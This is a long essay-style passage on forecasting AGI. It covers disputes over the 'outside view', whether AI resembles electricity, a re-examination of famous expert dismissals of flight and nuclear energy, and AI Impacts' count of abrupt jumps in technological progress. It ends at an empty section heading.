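A more serious charge in the same thread was that people faced with such questions decide on the conclusion first, search for a class that supports it, and then invoke the authority of the outside view. If so, citing the class hides the reasoning that produced the forecast. This is hard to prove against any particular person, but forecasters can make it less likely by writing down the rule for membership before looking up the outcomes, and by reporting the answers from the classes they rejected.

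### Should people stop saying "outside view"?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thought the term "outside view" was doing harm. *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) argues that the outside view would be an excellent way to predict the next AGI takeoff if many had already happened. Kokotajlo considered the remark that opens the piece exactly backwards, because it says people must use the outside view to understand AGI takeoff since no one has ever seen one.

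Kokotajlo listed the things people called an "outside view", working from memory of hundreds of conversations. The list included forecasts from a reference class, trend extrapolations, averages of several methods, deference to surveys or markets, corrections for a suspected bias, and the feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. One well-known forecast of AI timelines also appeared on Kokotajlo's list of inside views. Kokotajlo's rough impression was that only about 20 percent of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

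The evidence for the outside view is mostly evidence for using reference classes. Someone who says "on the outside view, this seems unlikely" may have a data set, as Tom Davidson did when he estimated the arrival of AGI from four classes of past developments. But the speaker may only find the idea weird, and the phrase makes that reaction sound as well tested as a reference-class forecast of rail costs. Kokotajlo recommended dropping the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the method instead: "reference class," "analogy," "trend," "deference," or "intuition."

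An early critic called this a linguistic solution to a disagreement about method. The critic argued that if people trust outside views too much, it would be better to say so directly, and that most intellectuals trust them too little anyway. The critic also had a good answer to the complaint about tennis. Participants in forecasting tournaments often forecast well, even though they can choose among many classes for every political question and have no clear rule for choosing. So the freedom to choose doesn't always ruin forecasts, but it may do much more harm with AGI, where forecasters don't find out within a few months whether they chose badly.

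Two later reviews of *Taboo "Outside View"* on the forum LessWrong disagree in a similar way. One reviewer found the distinction very useful and objected that people also misuse the word "truth", yet nobody proposes giving it up. This reviewer would have preferred to ask people to be more specific, and had found that the slogan "taboo the outside view" made conversations worse. Kokotajlo answered that other people had found it helpful. The other reviewer kept using the terms to distinguish between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms, but agreed that calling Hanson's series of growth rates an "outside view" had made the argument sound stronger than it was.

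The milder proposal seems right. Whatever anyone calls the method, a listener needs to know which cases are in the class, how many there are and who chose them. If the speaker can give these details, "outside view" is a safe term to use. Switching to "prior" wouldn't help much without them.

### Is AI like electricity?

The word "singularity" has become less fashionable, but the dispute about reference classes continues. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because people and organizations need time to change how they work.

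Electric power in factories is the best example. Owners who replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big improvements came only after they put small motors on individual machines, rearranged the factory floor to suit the flow of work, and trained people to work in the new way. That took about 40 years. If AI is similar, impressive inventions in the laboratory won't produce equally sudden changes outside it.

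The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo went on to lead, disagreed. Its reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), pointed out that many doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using AI within a few years. It also argued that AI might automate AI research. Electric motors never helped to invent better motors in that way, but an AI company that automated its research could make rapid progress before hospitals and factories had reorganized.

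The two sides were closer than their titles suggest. In a joint article later in 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, members of both groups agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology as long as it fell short of a strong form of AGI, and that a strong AGI deployed soon would not be normal. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about whether and when such a system would arrive. The history of electricity provides almost no evidence about that, because it concerns how fast a working invention spreads.

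Electricity is a single case, so it is useful for suggesting a cause of slow adoption that we can look for in AI. Part of that cause is missing, since factories had to be physically rebuilt, while most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI needs. But a hospital that wants to let AI make diagnoses still has to settle who is responsible for mistakes, which faster software doesn't do. The comparison therefore gives a reason to expect slow adoption in hospitals, and much less reason to expect it in programming.

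In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that such disputes are really about the history of technology, and that expertise in AI can't resolve them. They divide the participants into "transformationalists," who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics." The two camps differ over whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress accelerates, stays steady or slows down.

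Their best illustration is a long disagreement between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil grants that each technology improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, in an S-curve. But each new technology takes over from the one before, and Kurzweil believes that together they produce endless exponential growth. Modis believes the whole history of progress is one large S-curve, and that we are near the middle of it.

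The past can't easily decide between them. The usual S-curve has the formula

L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where L is the ceiling, k the growth rate, t the time and m the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, this is almost the same as the exponential L × e^(k(t − m)). Even when the S-curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential is only about 11 percent higher. Kurzweil accordingly says that he and Modis disagree only about how soon the curve will level off.

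Computer chips also serve as evidence for opposing views of technological progress. Kurzweil treats their exponential improvement as the model for technology in general, while economists studying research productivity cite them as a sign that ideas are getting harder to find. Fisher and Severini quote an estimate that research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years. They think that asking AI experts when AGI will arrive doesn't avoid choosing between these histories, because the experts may have absorbed one of them before answering.

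Fisher and Severini conclude that the transformationalists carry a heavy burden of argument, because their case requires both that non-biological intelligence is possible and that progress stays exponential. This seems a little one-sided. Some arguments for AGI don't require endless exponential growth, and a forecast that little will change also depends on a choice of history, as they partly acknowledge when they criticize Modis.

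They also go too far in saying that the answers are beyond scientific proof. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal output, expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent, but in the United States it has since passed 90 percent. Both forecasts included a number, so we could check them and find that they were wrong.

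## The standard examples of sudden breakthroughs

Unlike Adams, who expected too much of the future, Modis expected too little. People who argue that a powerful technology could arrive almost without warning rely on underestimates like his, especially those by leading experts. They tend to cite the same forecasts, by Wilbur Wright on flight and by Ernest Rutherford and Enrico Fermi on nuclear energy.

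Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, used these cases to answer people who wanted to postpone work on AI safety until AGI was close. The title alludes to a 1968 experiment in which a room filled with smoke while students answered a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people surrounded by others who seem unconcerned are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works because it makes leaving the building socially acceptable. He expects no equivalent alarm for AGI, only signs that people can keep arguing about.

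Yudkowsky claims that key technologies "very often" still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the scientists who are about to build them. An expert who says "fifty years" mostly means that they can't see how to build the technology, which feels the same whether it is two years away or fifty. Everyone else is worse placed to judge, because a technology arrives when the best-informed people in the world can build it, but most of us judge how far off it is by what we know ourselves. He doesn't claim that such forecasts are always wrong, since people also said that flight was decades away when it really was.

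He had once tested such confidence at a conference where well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, much more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was between 50 and 60 percent, and within months it had reached about 70.

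The philosopher Toby Ord used some of the same cases in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. He concluded, more modestly, that when eminent scientists confidently dismiss a technology, we have reason to be sceptical of it, "but not to bet our lives against it."

Michael Aird largely agreed with both conclusions but thought the evidence for them was weaker than it looked. In *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), he reexamined the cases one by one, often using Ord's footnotes.

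### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

In November 1908, Wilbur Wright accepted a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France. According to Great Aviation Quotes, he said in his speech that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. He added that the brothers were flying two years later, and that the shock had made him avoid predictions ever since. The evidence for this famous forecast is therefore a story Wright told seven years later in an acceptance speech.

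In August 1901, the Wright brothers' new glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated, and they went home from North Carolina doubting that they would continue. Accounts of Wilbur's prediction differ, however. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* reproduces a written account in which Wilbur recalled predicting that men would fly one day, but not in the brothers' lifetime. He was 34, so this is roughly the same as predicting fifty years. Orville later remembered his brother saying that it would not happen within a thousand years.

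Aird suggests that Wright may have made the story up, that his memory may have embellished it, or that he was only expressing frustration. Invention seems the least likely, since both brothers remembered a gloomy remark, although they had told the story together for years and so were not really independent witnesses. Frustration seems much more plausible. In a May 1900 letter quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, Wilbur described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man." In September 1901, a few weeks after the remark to Orville, he told a meeting of engineers in Chicago that the best available figures for air pressure on wings contained serious errors. That autumn the brothers tested more than 200 wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel, and their next glider was about twice as efficient as any before it.

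Wright therefore seems to have held this view for a few weeks, at a low point, while relying on bad data. Aird adds that Wright expressed it privately, so it is weak evidence about the forecasts that experts publish. That is fair, but Yudkowsky's argument is about how a problem feels to the person working on it, and a private complaint may be better evidence of that than a careful public statement.

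Ord mentions a "staggering" list of eminent scientists who thought flight was impossible or decades away, but names none of them. Yudkowsky refers readers to a list of quotations without sources. Aird looked up the first and last quotations, and found support for the first but only other unsourced pages for the last.

There is better evidence that the public was sceptical. Wilbur Wright testified in a lawsuit in 1909 that people treated human flight as "the standard of impossibility," according to Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*. *They Wouldn't Believe* (Kelly, 1955) argues that newspapers missed the story after the first flights in December 1903 because journalists could not believe that men had flown. People who rejected the news afterward presumably had not expected it. But this evidence is a poor substitute for a record of what engineers forecast.

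### Rutherford's moonshine

On September 11, 1933, Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that hopes of getting useful energy from atoms were moonshine. In Ord's account, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction "the very next morning."

A New Zealand newspaper reported Rutherford's speech two days later (Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom*, 1933), so the evidence for the remark doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The reports differ in wording, which matters because the strongest version is a bad forecast and the mildest is hardly a forecast at all. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a version in which Rutherford limited the claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. The New Zealand report contains no such limit, and in another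 account he said that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value.

Rutherford's reasoning was sound given the evidence he had. Physicists in his laboratory had recently split lithium atoms by firing protons at them with a particle accelerator. Each split released about 17 times the energy of a million-volt proton, but only about one proton in 100 million split an atom, so the process used far more energy than it released.

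Neutrons offered a possible alternative to accelerators. James Chadwick had identified the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory the year before. A neutron has no electric charge, so an atomic nucleus doesn't repel it. Szilard read about the speech in the newspaper and, while crossing a London street, realized that an element that absorbed one neutron and released two could keep a reaction going without an accelerator.

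The essay *Technology Forecasting* treats this as a typical mistake. Pessimists focus on one approach and show that it won't work, but a technology needs only one approach that does. If there are ten independent approaches, each with a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 65 percent. Real approaches are rarely independent, since they may all depend on the same missing discovery, but an expert who considers only one will still be too pessimistic.

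Rutherford soon saw the potential of neutrons. By January 1936 he was saying in a public lecture that they opened up "new possibilities," if someone could find a way to produce them in quantity using little energy. Around 1930, he had also privately suggested to a senior defense official that nuclear research might one day matter to the country's security. Ord mentions in a footnote that Rutherford may have been trying to hide a possible weapon, but thinks this would still show that we can't trust the confident public statements of leading authorities. Aird would limit that lesson to cases where the authorities have a reason to mislead.

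"The very next morning" exaggerates how quickly events proved Rutherford wrong. The date of Szilard's idea is uncertain, and he did not know which element would work. His first candidate was beryllium, which doesn't. His 1934 patent application relied partly on particles that nobody had observed. Chemists in Berlin discovered the reaction he needed in December 1938, when they found that neutrons could split uranium. That was more than five years after Rutherford's speech, still a short time for something Rutherford may have thought would never happen.

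Rutherford's forecast also helped bring about the discovery that proved it wrong. The American Nuclear Society's *80 years ago, Leo Szilard envisioned neutron chain reaction* notes that Szilard tended to treat such dismissals as a challenge. For Aird, this made the failure less surprising, because the chain reaction wasn't about to be discovered anyway. One commenter replied that it made matters worse, because Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his dismissal would inspire the discovery, which shows how unpredictable technology is. And if forecasts regularly backfired, the greatest dangers would come from whatever experts dismissed most firmly.

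Aird partly conceded, but doubted that forecasts backfire often enough to outweigh a weak general tendency toward accuracy. The commenter seems right about unpredictability, but a forecast can backfire only if someone who can refute it hears it and cares, which limits the lesson. Yudkowsky's conference panel had such a listener in Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Yudkowsky says the panelists knew that if they named anything too easy, Hassabis would have DeepMind do it.

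### The other physicists

Someone looking for a failed forecast about nuclear energy has plenty to choose from, and so does someone looking for a successful one. Badash and colleagues collected four decades of opinion:

| Who | When | View of atomic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Francis Aston, chemist | 1922 | Its release might be humanity's greatest achievement |
| Vladimir Vernadsky, mineralogist | 1922 | Inevitable, perhaps soon, perhaps in a century |
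| J. B. S. Haldane, biochemist | 1924 | It would come, but after travel to the moon |
| Albert Einstein, physicist | 1934 | Attempts to release it were fruitless, by a newspaper's account |
| Frédéric Joliot-Curie, physicist | 1935 | Scientists would learn to set off nuclear chain reactions |
| Niels Bohr, physicist | 1936 | It seemed more remote the more physicists learned |

An author could quote Einstein and Bohr to show that experts are hopeless at forecasting, or Joliot-Curie and Vernadsky to show that they are farsighted. The table also isn't a random sample, because historians tend to preserve the remarks of people who were or became famous.

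A small collection from 1933 comes closer to one, because a journalist put it together before anyone knew the answer. After Rutherford's speech, an Associated Press story reported the reactions of five American scientists. The physicist Isidor Rabi and the chemists Victor La Mer and Samuel Lind agreed with him. H. H. Sheldon and Ernest Lawrence were unwilling to rule out atomic energy, and Lawrence intended to keep trying. Five scientists are too few to establish a rate, and they were responding to someone else's claim. But a three-to-two split gives a very different impression from the moonshine quotation alone.

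The record also supports Yudkowsky's idea that opinion doesn't track how close a breakthrough is. Hopes may have peaked in 1932, after the accelerator experiments. Several of the strongest doubts came between 1933 and 1936, only a few years before the discovery of fission.

### Fermi's ten percent

In 1939, after the discovery of fission, Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction in uranium was a "remote possibility." Less than four years later he directed the first one, in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Ord tells the story this way in the main text of *The Precipice*.

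According to Ord's footnote, when someone asked Fermi what he meant by "remote," he said ten percent. Rabi, who had sided with Rutherford six years earlier, replied that ten percent is not remote if it is the chance that we will die, and that a patient with pneumonia would be alarmed by those odds.

Yudkowsky reports the same estimate as 90 percent confidence that a chain reaction was impossible, which is accurate but sounds much worse than a ten percent chance of success. He also recalls Fermi saying a year later that useful nuclear power would be fifty years away if it was possible at all, though Yudkowsky had lost the source. Qualifications are easily lost when stories are retold. The 80,000 Hours interview page *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* repeats Fermi's "remote possibility" without the ten percent, and Wright's fifty years without mentioning that Wright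 told the story in 1908.

Aird points out that Fermi may not have made a mistake. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the things they call ten percent likely will happen, and this may have been one of them. To find out whether Fermi was well calibrated, we would need many of his forecasts, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

A single forecast provides a little evidence. Suppose that events a good forecaster calls 10 percent likely happen 10 percent of the time, while events a pessimist calls 10 percent likely happen 50 percent of the time. If one of these events happens, the evidence favors a pessimist over a good forecaster by five to one. But this holds only if someone chose which forecast to examine before knowing the outcome, and people remember Fermi's forecast because of its outcome.

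Commenters disagreed about how much the footnote matters. One said that learning what Fermi meant had changed their view of the story. Another replied that things would look very different if everyone knew that experts who dismissed AGI meant ten percent, and that a forecast that misleads its listeners is about as bad for them as a wrong one. This commenter also argued that Fermi lacked most of the information he needed, since he thought a chain reaction was probably impossible only a few years before he achieved one. Aird answered that poor communication is easy to fix by asking for a number, as someone did with Fermi. Asking for a number wouldn't help an expert who is wrong, and might even make the error more persuasive.

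### The news from Hiroshima

Most of the world first learned of atomic bombs from the headlines about Hiroshima in August 1945. Yudkowsky gives a significant probability to AGI arriving in the same way, with few signs visible outside the project that builds it, because he considers that the simplest way for things to go.

The atomic bomb surprised people because governments kept the work secret, and this example doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. Nobody told Harry Truman about the bomb during his few months as vice president, and most of the people who worked on it did not know what it was for. Aird thought this secrecy made the bomb a poor guide to AI, which companies were developing fairly openly in 2020. He also noted that more people knew something about nuclear work than people might assume. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had their own nuclear programs, and Soviet leaders knew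 about the American and German ones.

Kokotajlo replied that what matters is how open AI research will be when the major advances come, and he thought it would probably be closed by then. He noted that OpenAI had already begun to publish less. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the comparison depend on secrecy. Hiroshima shows that a secret project can surprise outsiders, so anyone who applies the example to another technology first has to predict that its developers will keep their work secret.

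Aird knew of no clear evidence about what people outside the secret programs had expected, but Badash and colleagues provide some. According to them, it was common knowledge in 1939 that fission might lead to an enormously destructive bomb. But nuclear physicists considered such a bomb, which was built six years later, too distant to think through carefully, and assumed that the next generation would build it if anyone did.

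That is probably the best evidence for Yudkowsky's claim in these stories, although neither he nor Ord relies on it. It describes what a whole field expected, and three historians reconstructed it from what people said during that year, while Wright's fifty-year estimate was one man's remark after a bad summer. The physicists' mistake was also about timing, since they had the right weapon in mind.

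### Happening and being common

Even if all four cases were clear failures, they would show only that experts sometimes dismiss a technology shortly before it arrives, and a single good example is enough to show that. To know whether such mistakes are common, we also need to know how many dismissals turned out to be right.

Aird suspected that Ord and Yudkowsky had not chosen their cases at random. They may have looked for failed forecasts that supported their point, remembered some from earlier searches, or known many forecasts and mentioned the ones that fit. All of these are selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because of how they ended. An author who wanted to show that technologies arrive late could choose fusion power in the same way.

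Aird was also suspicious because Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, draws on the same stories as Ord and Yudkowsky. Aird thought they had most likely influenced one another. But they may also have chosen these cases because few others are as clear. If so, the flaws in these cases are weak evidence that clear failures are hard to find. Aird had not searched for others, and the physicists' views in 1939 suggest that a search would find some.

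Some invented numbers show how much depends on the method of selection. Suppose experts have dismissed technologies 1,000 times, that 1 percent of these dismissals were bad failures, and that each was independent of the rest. There would be about ten bad failures on average. The number of failures follows a binomial distribution, so the probability of at least four is

1 − [P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3)] ≈ 1 − 0.01 = 0.99,

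where P(k) is the probability of exactly k failures. An author who searches hard enough would almost certainly find four. If half of all dismissals were bad failures, there would be about 500, and the author would again find four. The discovery is almost equally likely in both cases, so it says very little about which rate is right.

Suppose someone draws four dismissals at random. The probability that all four are bad failures is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, if the failure rate is 1 percent, and 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent, if it is 50 percent.

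| Share of dismissals that fail badly | Chance that at least four failures exist among 1,000 | Chance that four random draws are all failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.000000000001 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.00000001 |
| 50% | practically 100% | 0.06 |

If four cases picked at random all turned out to be failures, they would favor the 50 percent rate over the 1 percent rate by more than six million to one, but four failures that someone found by searching favor it by about 1.01 to 1.

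Finding four dismissals that failed badly, even by searching for them, can still be evidence against a very low failure rate. The strength of that evidence depends on the total number of dismissals, which nobody has counted. If one dismissal in 1,000 failed badly, four failures would be surprising in a small set, but 10,000 dismissals would produce about ten. The four cases also come from only two technologies and aren't independent, since Rutherford, Fermi and Hiroshima all belong to the history of nuclear energy.

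### Can a hand-picked case still count?

One commenter defended small samples by arguing that someone who has no idea how much a gram is learns a lot from the weight of one jelly baby, because they then know roughly what the others weigh. Aird agreed but pointed out that how the sample was drawn matters more than its size. The jelly baby has to be picked at random. If someone picks the largest one, its weight shows only how heavy jelly babies can get.

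Kokotajlo had a better defense, which was that even hand-picked cases are informative if they come from a small enough set. If there have been only 100 important technological advances, and airplanes and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2 percent took almost the whole world by surprise. If both belong among the top 20, then at least 10 percent of the top 20 did.

This avoids the selection problem by supplying the missing total, and since other advances may also have been surprises, it gives a minimum for the share that were. Aird accepted the point, noting that it applies to the most important technologies and not to technology in general. However, someone has to draw up the list. People may rank the airplane and the bomb so highly partly because they arrived so dramatically, and it isn't obvious whether the electric motor is one advance or several. But even with a longer list,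 the minimum would not be negligible for a technology as consequential as AGI.

Another commenter doubted that the flaws in these cases were any worse than those in an average expert prediction from the twentieth century. Anyone who wants to excuse a failed forecast can say that the expert was exasperated, spoke loosely or didn't know about secret work. Aird thought this objection had some merit. The remedy is to apply the same standard to successes, so that if a vague dismissal doesn't count as a failure when the technology soon arrives, it also doesn't count as a success when the technology never arrives.

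### Which conclusions survive

Almost all of Ord's conclusion still holds, because it requires only that confident experts are sometimes badly wrong. If one in a hundred of their dismissals is wrong, it is reasonable to believe them and still prepare in case they are mistaken, if the danger is great enough. Rabi used pneumonia as an example to make the same point.

Yudkowsky's claim that experts are "very often" wrong in this way goes further than the evidence in these stories. Aird thought the cases should change our minds substantially only if we started out believing that experts are almost certainly right, though he conceded that many people may believe that.

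Yudkowsky's explanation of the failures is better supported. Wright, Rutherford and Fermi all judged the future by the methods and data they had at the time, and the physicists of the 1930s grew more doubtful shortly before the breakthrough. If experts say "fifty years" whether a technology is near or far, we learn almost nothing from that estimate about when it will arrive. A forecaster should then set it aside and rely on other evidence, rather than treat the experts' dismissal as a sign that the technology is close.

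The stories are also better evidence of surprise than of speed. The Wrights had been working on flight since 1899, and scientists had been discussing atomic energy for more than thirty years before anyone discovered fission. Estimating how often progress itself jumps requires cases chosen without regard to what experts had predicted. Kokotajlo suggested starting with a collection by the research group AI Impacts, which had looked for technologies that broke sharply with earlier trends. Such technologies may also be unusually surprising, but he thought they were surely a less biased sample than the cases that Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell all use.

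## Counting abrupt jumps in technological progress

Kokotajlo helped build the collection he recommended. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers at AI Impacts looked for abrupt jumps in technological progress to learn how likely one is in AI. They measured what technologies could do and ignored what experts had predicted, so their results don't depend on what Wright or Fermi meant.

### Measuring a jump in years

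AI Impacts (2019) gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt jumps in technological progress. The researchers asked people on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for examples, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. For each technology they pursued, they chose something to measure, such as the pounds of cotton a person could gin in a day, and collected past figures for it. They never finished investigating about fifty of the suggestions.

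The size of a jump is the time the earlier trend would have needed to make the same progress, minus the time that actually passed. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives an example. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new device reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of earlier progress, and it took 5 years, so the jump is

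(800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95 years.

If the trend is exponential, the same calculation uses the logarithm of the measure.

AI Impacts calls a jump large if it equals at least 100 years of progress, and moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years. A jump is robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend. When the data are noisy or sparse, almost any new point will fall off the trend line, so doing so is little evidence of a real departure.

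Subtracting the years that passed means that if nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives all at once, the jump is zero. The change would probably still seem abrupt to people who lived through it.

### Ten events

The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 of the 38 (32 percent) had at least one that was both large and robust. Ten events account for all the large, robust jumps.

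| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German cannon, 1918 | Altitude reached by a human-made object | 227 |
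| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

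Some of these jumps were hardly breakthroughs. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. They then sold it to buyers who used it to lay the second telegraph cable.

Gradual progress can also produce a jump if a technology has to cross a threshold before its improvements count. Katja Grace explains the jump in transatlantic speed this way in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). The Wrights' first airplane could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Airplanes kept getting faster, but this did not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first nonstop crossing, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

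Missiles were similar. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can't cross the Atlantic unless it starts at about 7,000 knots, far faster than any airplane of the 1950s. Anyone following rocket speeds could have predicted that the record for crossing the Atlantic would jump as soon as a rocket had the range, so even a jump of about 500 years need not be a surprise.

### A jump in one measure and none in another

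Over roughly a thousand years before 1945, the best explosives improved from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. An early atomic bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion, though AI Impacts considers the evidence on cost weak. Power per unit of weight matters to an air force that wants to destroy a city with one airplane, but cost may matter more to the officials who fund it.

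The choice of trend line affects the size of a jump as much as the choice of measure does. On these rounded figures, explosives doubled in power about every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 doublings, or some 5,600 years of progress, which is not far from AI Impacts' figure of about 7,000. But if we assume that explosives improved by the same amount each year, instead of the same percentage, they gained only 0.0015 a year, and the jump equals about three million years of progress.

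Whether the *Great Eastern* was a large jump depends on which trend line we choose. British warships had been growing faster and faster, along a curve that would have reached infinite size around the late 1860s. If we expect ships to follow that curve, the jump shrinks from about 400 years to 11 or 13. Land speed records contain no jumps of ten years if we fit one straight line to them all, but four if we fit several.

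Small changes in the measure can also change the size of a jump. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the height of the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead if the trend tracks the tallest structure standing at the time. The first transatlantic telegraph was a jump of 2,085 years only for short messages, because it took 16 hours to send 98 words. A letter of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

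Neither of the two AI measures in the study contains a jump of ten years or more. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that, according to Grace, a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network whose success in a 2012 image-recognition contest set off the modern boom in AI, was only a few years ahead of the trend. The AlexNet result is weak evidence because the contest had been running for just two years, which is hardly enough to establish a trend.

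Jumps were much more common in some kinds of measure than in others. The table below includes jumps that were not robust.

| Kind of measure | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A technical feature, such as the intensity of light | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job, such as curing syphilis | 6 | 2 | 0 |
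| Everything else | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The third row is the relevant one for judging whether a technology will suddenly get much better at its main job, but it covers only six trends. Features are also easier to measure, and jumps in them are easier to find, which may explain part of the difference.

### Why 32 percent is an upper bound

AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 32 percent of the trends it investigated. It chose technologies that someone thought might have jumped, so it doesn't claim that this rate holds for all trends. The researchers call the figure a loose upper bound on the rate for similar trends. The bound isn't strict because they followed some trends for only a short part of their history and may have missed jumps outside it.

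The study also found that, on average, a trend had a 0.1 percent chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, but that such jumps supplied about 14 percent of a trend's total progress. The annual rate is a starting point for estimating whether a technology will jump next year. To estimate whether it will reach a particular level of performance in a jump, whenever that happens, the 14 percent share is the better starting point.

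Whether these jumps seem rare depends partly on what one expected. AI Impacts' earlier analysis, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, concluded that jumps of more than about ten years seemed rare in measures that people naturally use and care about. By 2020 Grace thought they were more common than that, though still not very common. She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed, but the team then found many in places where it wasn't particularly looking.

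*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, cites the study as a base rate. It argues that large jumps are rare when many people are trying to improve the same thing, because they divide the work into smaller problems. A sudden advance on one problem is then either limited by the others or averaged with slower progress on them. The argument is plausible, and an upper bound of 0.1 percent a year supports the claim that jumps are rare. But the study can't show that effort makes them rarer, which Grace listed as an open question. The study also measured jumps in calendar time, whereas the DeepMind paper assumes that AI will improve smoothly relative to computing power, data and research effort. The paper allows for a sudden acceleration in calendar time if AI takes over AI research.

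### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

Estimating a base rate instead of an upper bound requires choosing technologies without regard to whether they jumped. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had also studied jumps in ship size, did this by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. The list's editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps when they compiled it.

Sempere judged that 12 of the 50 technologies (24 percent) had probably made a "big" jump: aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminum production, radar, radio, the automobile, transistors and PCR, a method of copying DNA. Another 9 had probably made a medium jump and 11 a small one. The remaining 18, which included calendars, condoms and roller coasters, probably hadn't made a jump.

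"Big" is a looser standard than "large and robust." Sempere guessed that a thorough investigation would find that about a third of the 12 met AI Impacts' standard. That makes 4 out of 50, or 8 percent, which Sempere rounded to 10 percent.

The next step was a rate per year. Sempere set printing aside and counted the years until each of the other 11 technologies made its first big jump, starting from 1750 or from the beginning of the technology if that was later. The average wait was 88 years, which suggests a chance of about 1 percent a year for a technology that jumps at some point. For a technology that may never jump, Sempere multiplied the two figures:

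10% × 1% = 0.1% a year.

This matches AI Impacts' average, but the match is weaker than it looks because the 10 percent refers to large, robust jumps, while the 88 years are the average wait for a jump that is merely big. The result also depends heavily on the starting date. If we include printing and count from the first mention of each technology, the average wait is 1,055 years and the rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. For trends with at least one large, robust jump, AI Impacts found a rate of 0.2 percent.

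For most technologies, Sempere read the Wikipedia entry and judged whether there had been a jump, which took much less work than collecting measurements. This method can include jumps that nobody measured at the time, but the result depends on one person's idea of a jump. Sempere suspected that someone interested in jumps would see too many of them, and suggested averaging several people's judgments.

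A list made for another purpose has its own biases. Sempere mentions that Wikipedia's editors may favor technologies that come easily to mind and those from the English-speaking world. A more serious problem for forecasters is that nearly everything on the list worked. It includes perpetual motion machines, but few ordinary projects that ran out of money. The sample can therefore give a rough idea of how often successful technologies made abrupt jumps, but almost no idea of how often attempts at new technologies succeed.

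### Where the two samples overlap

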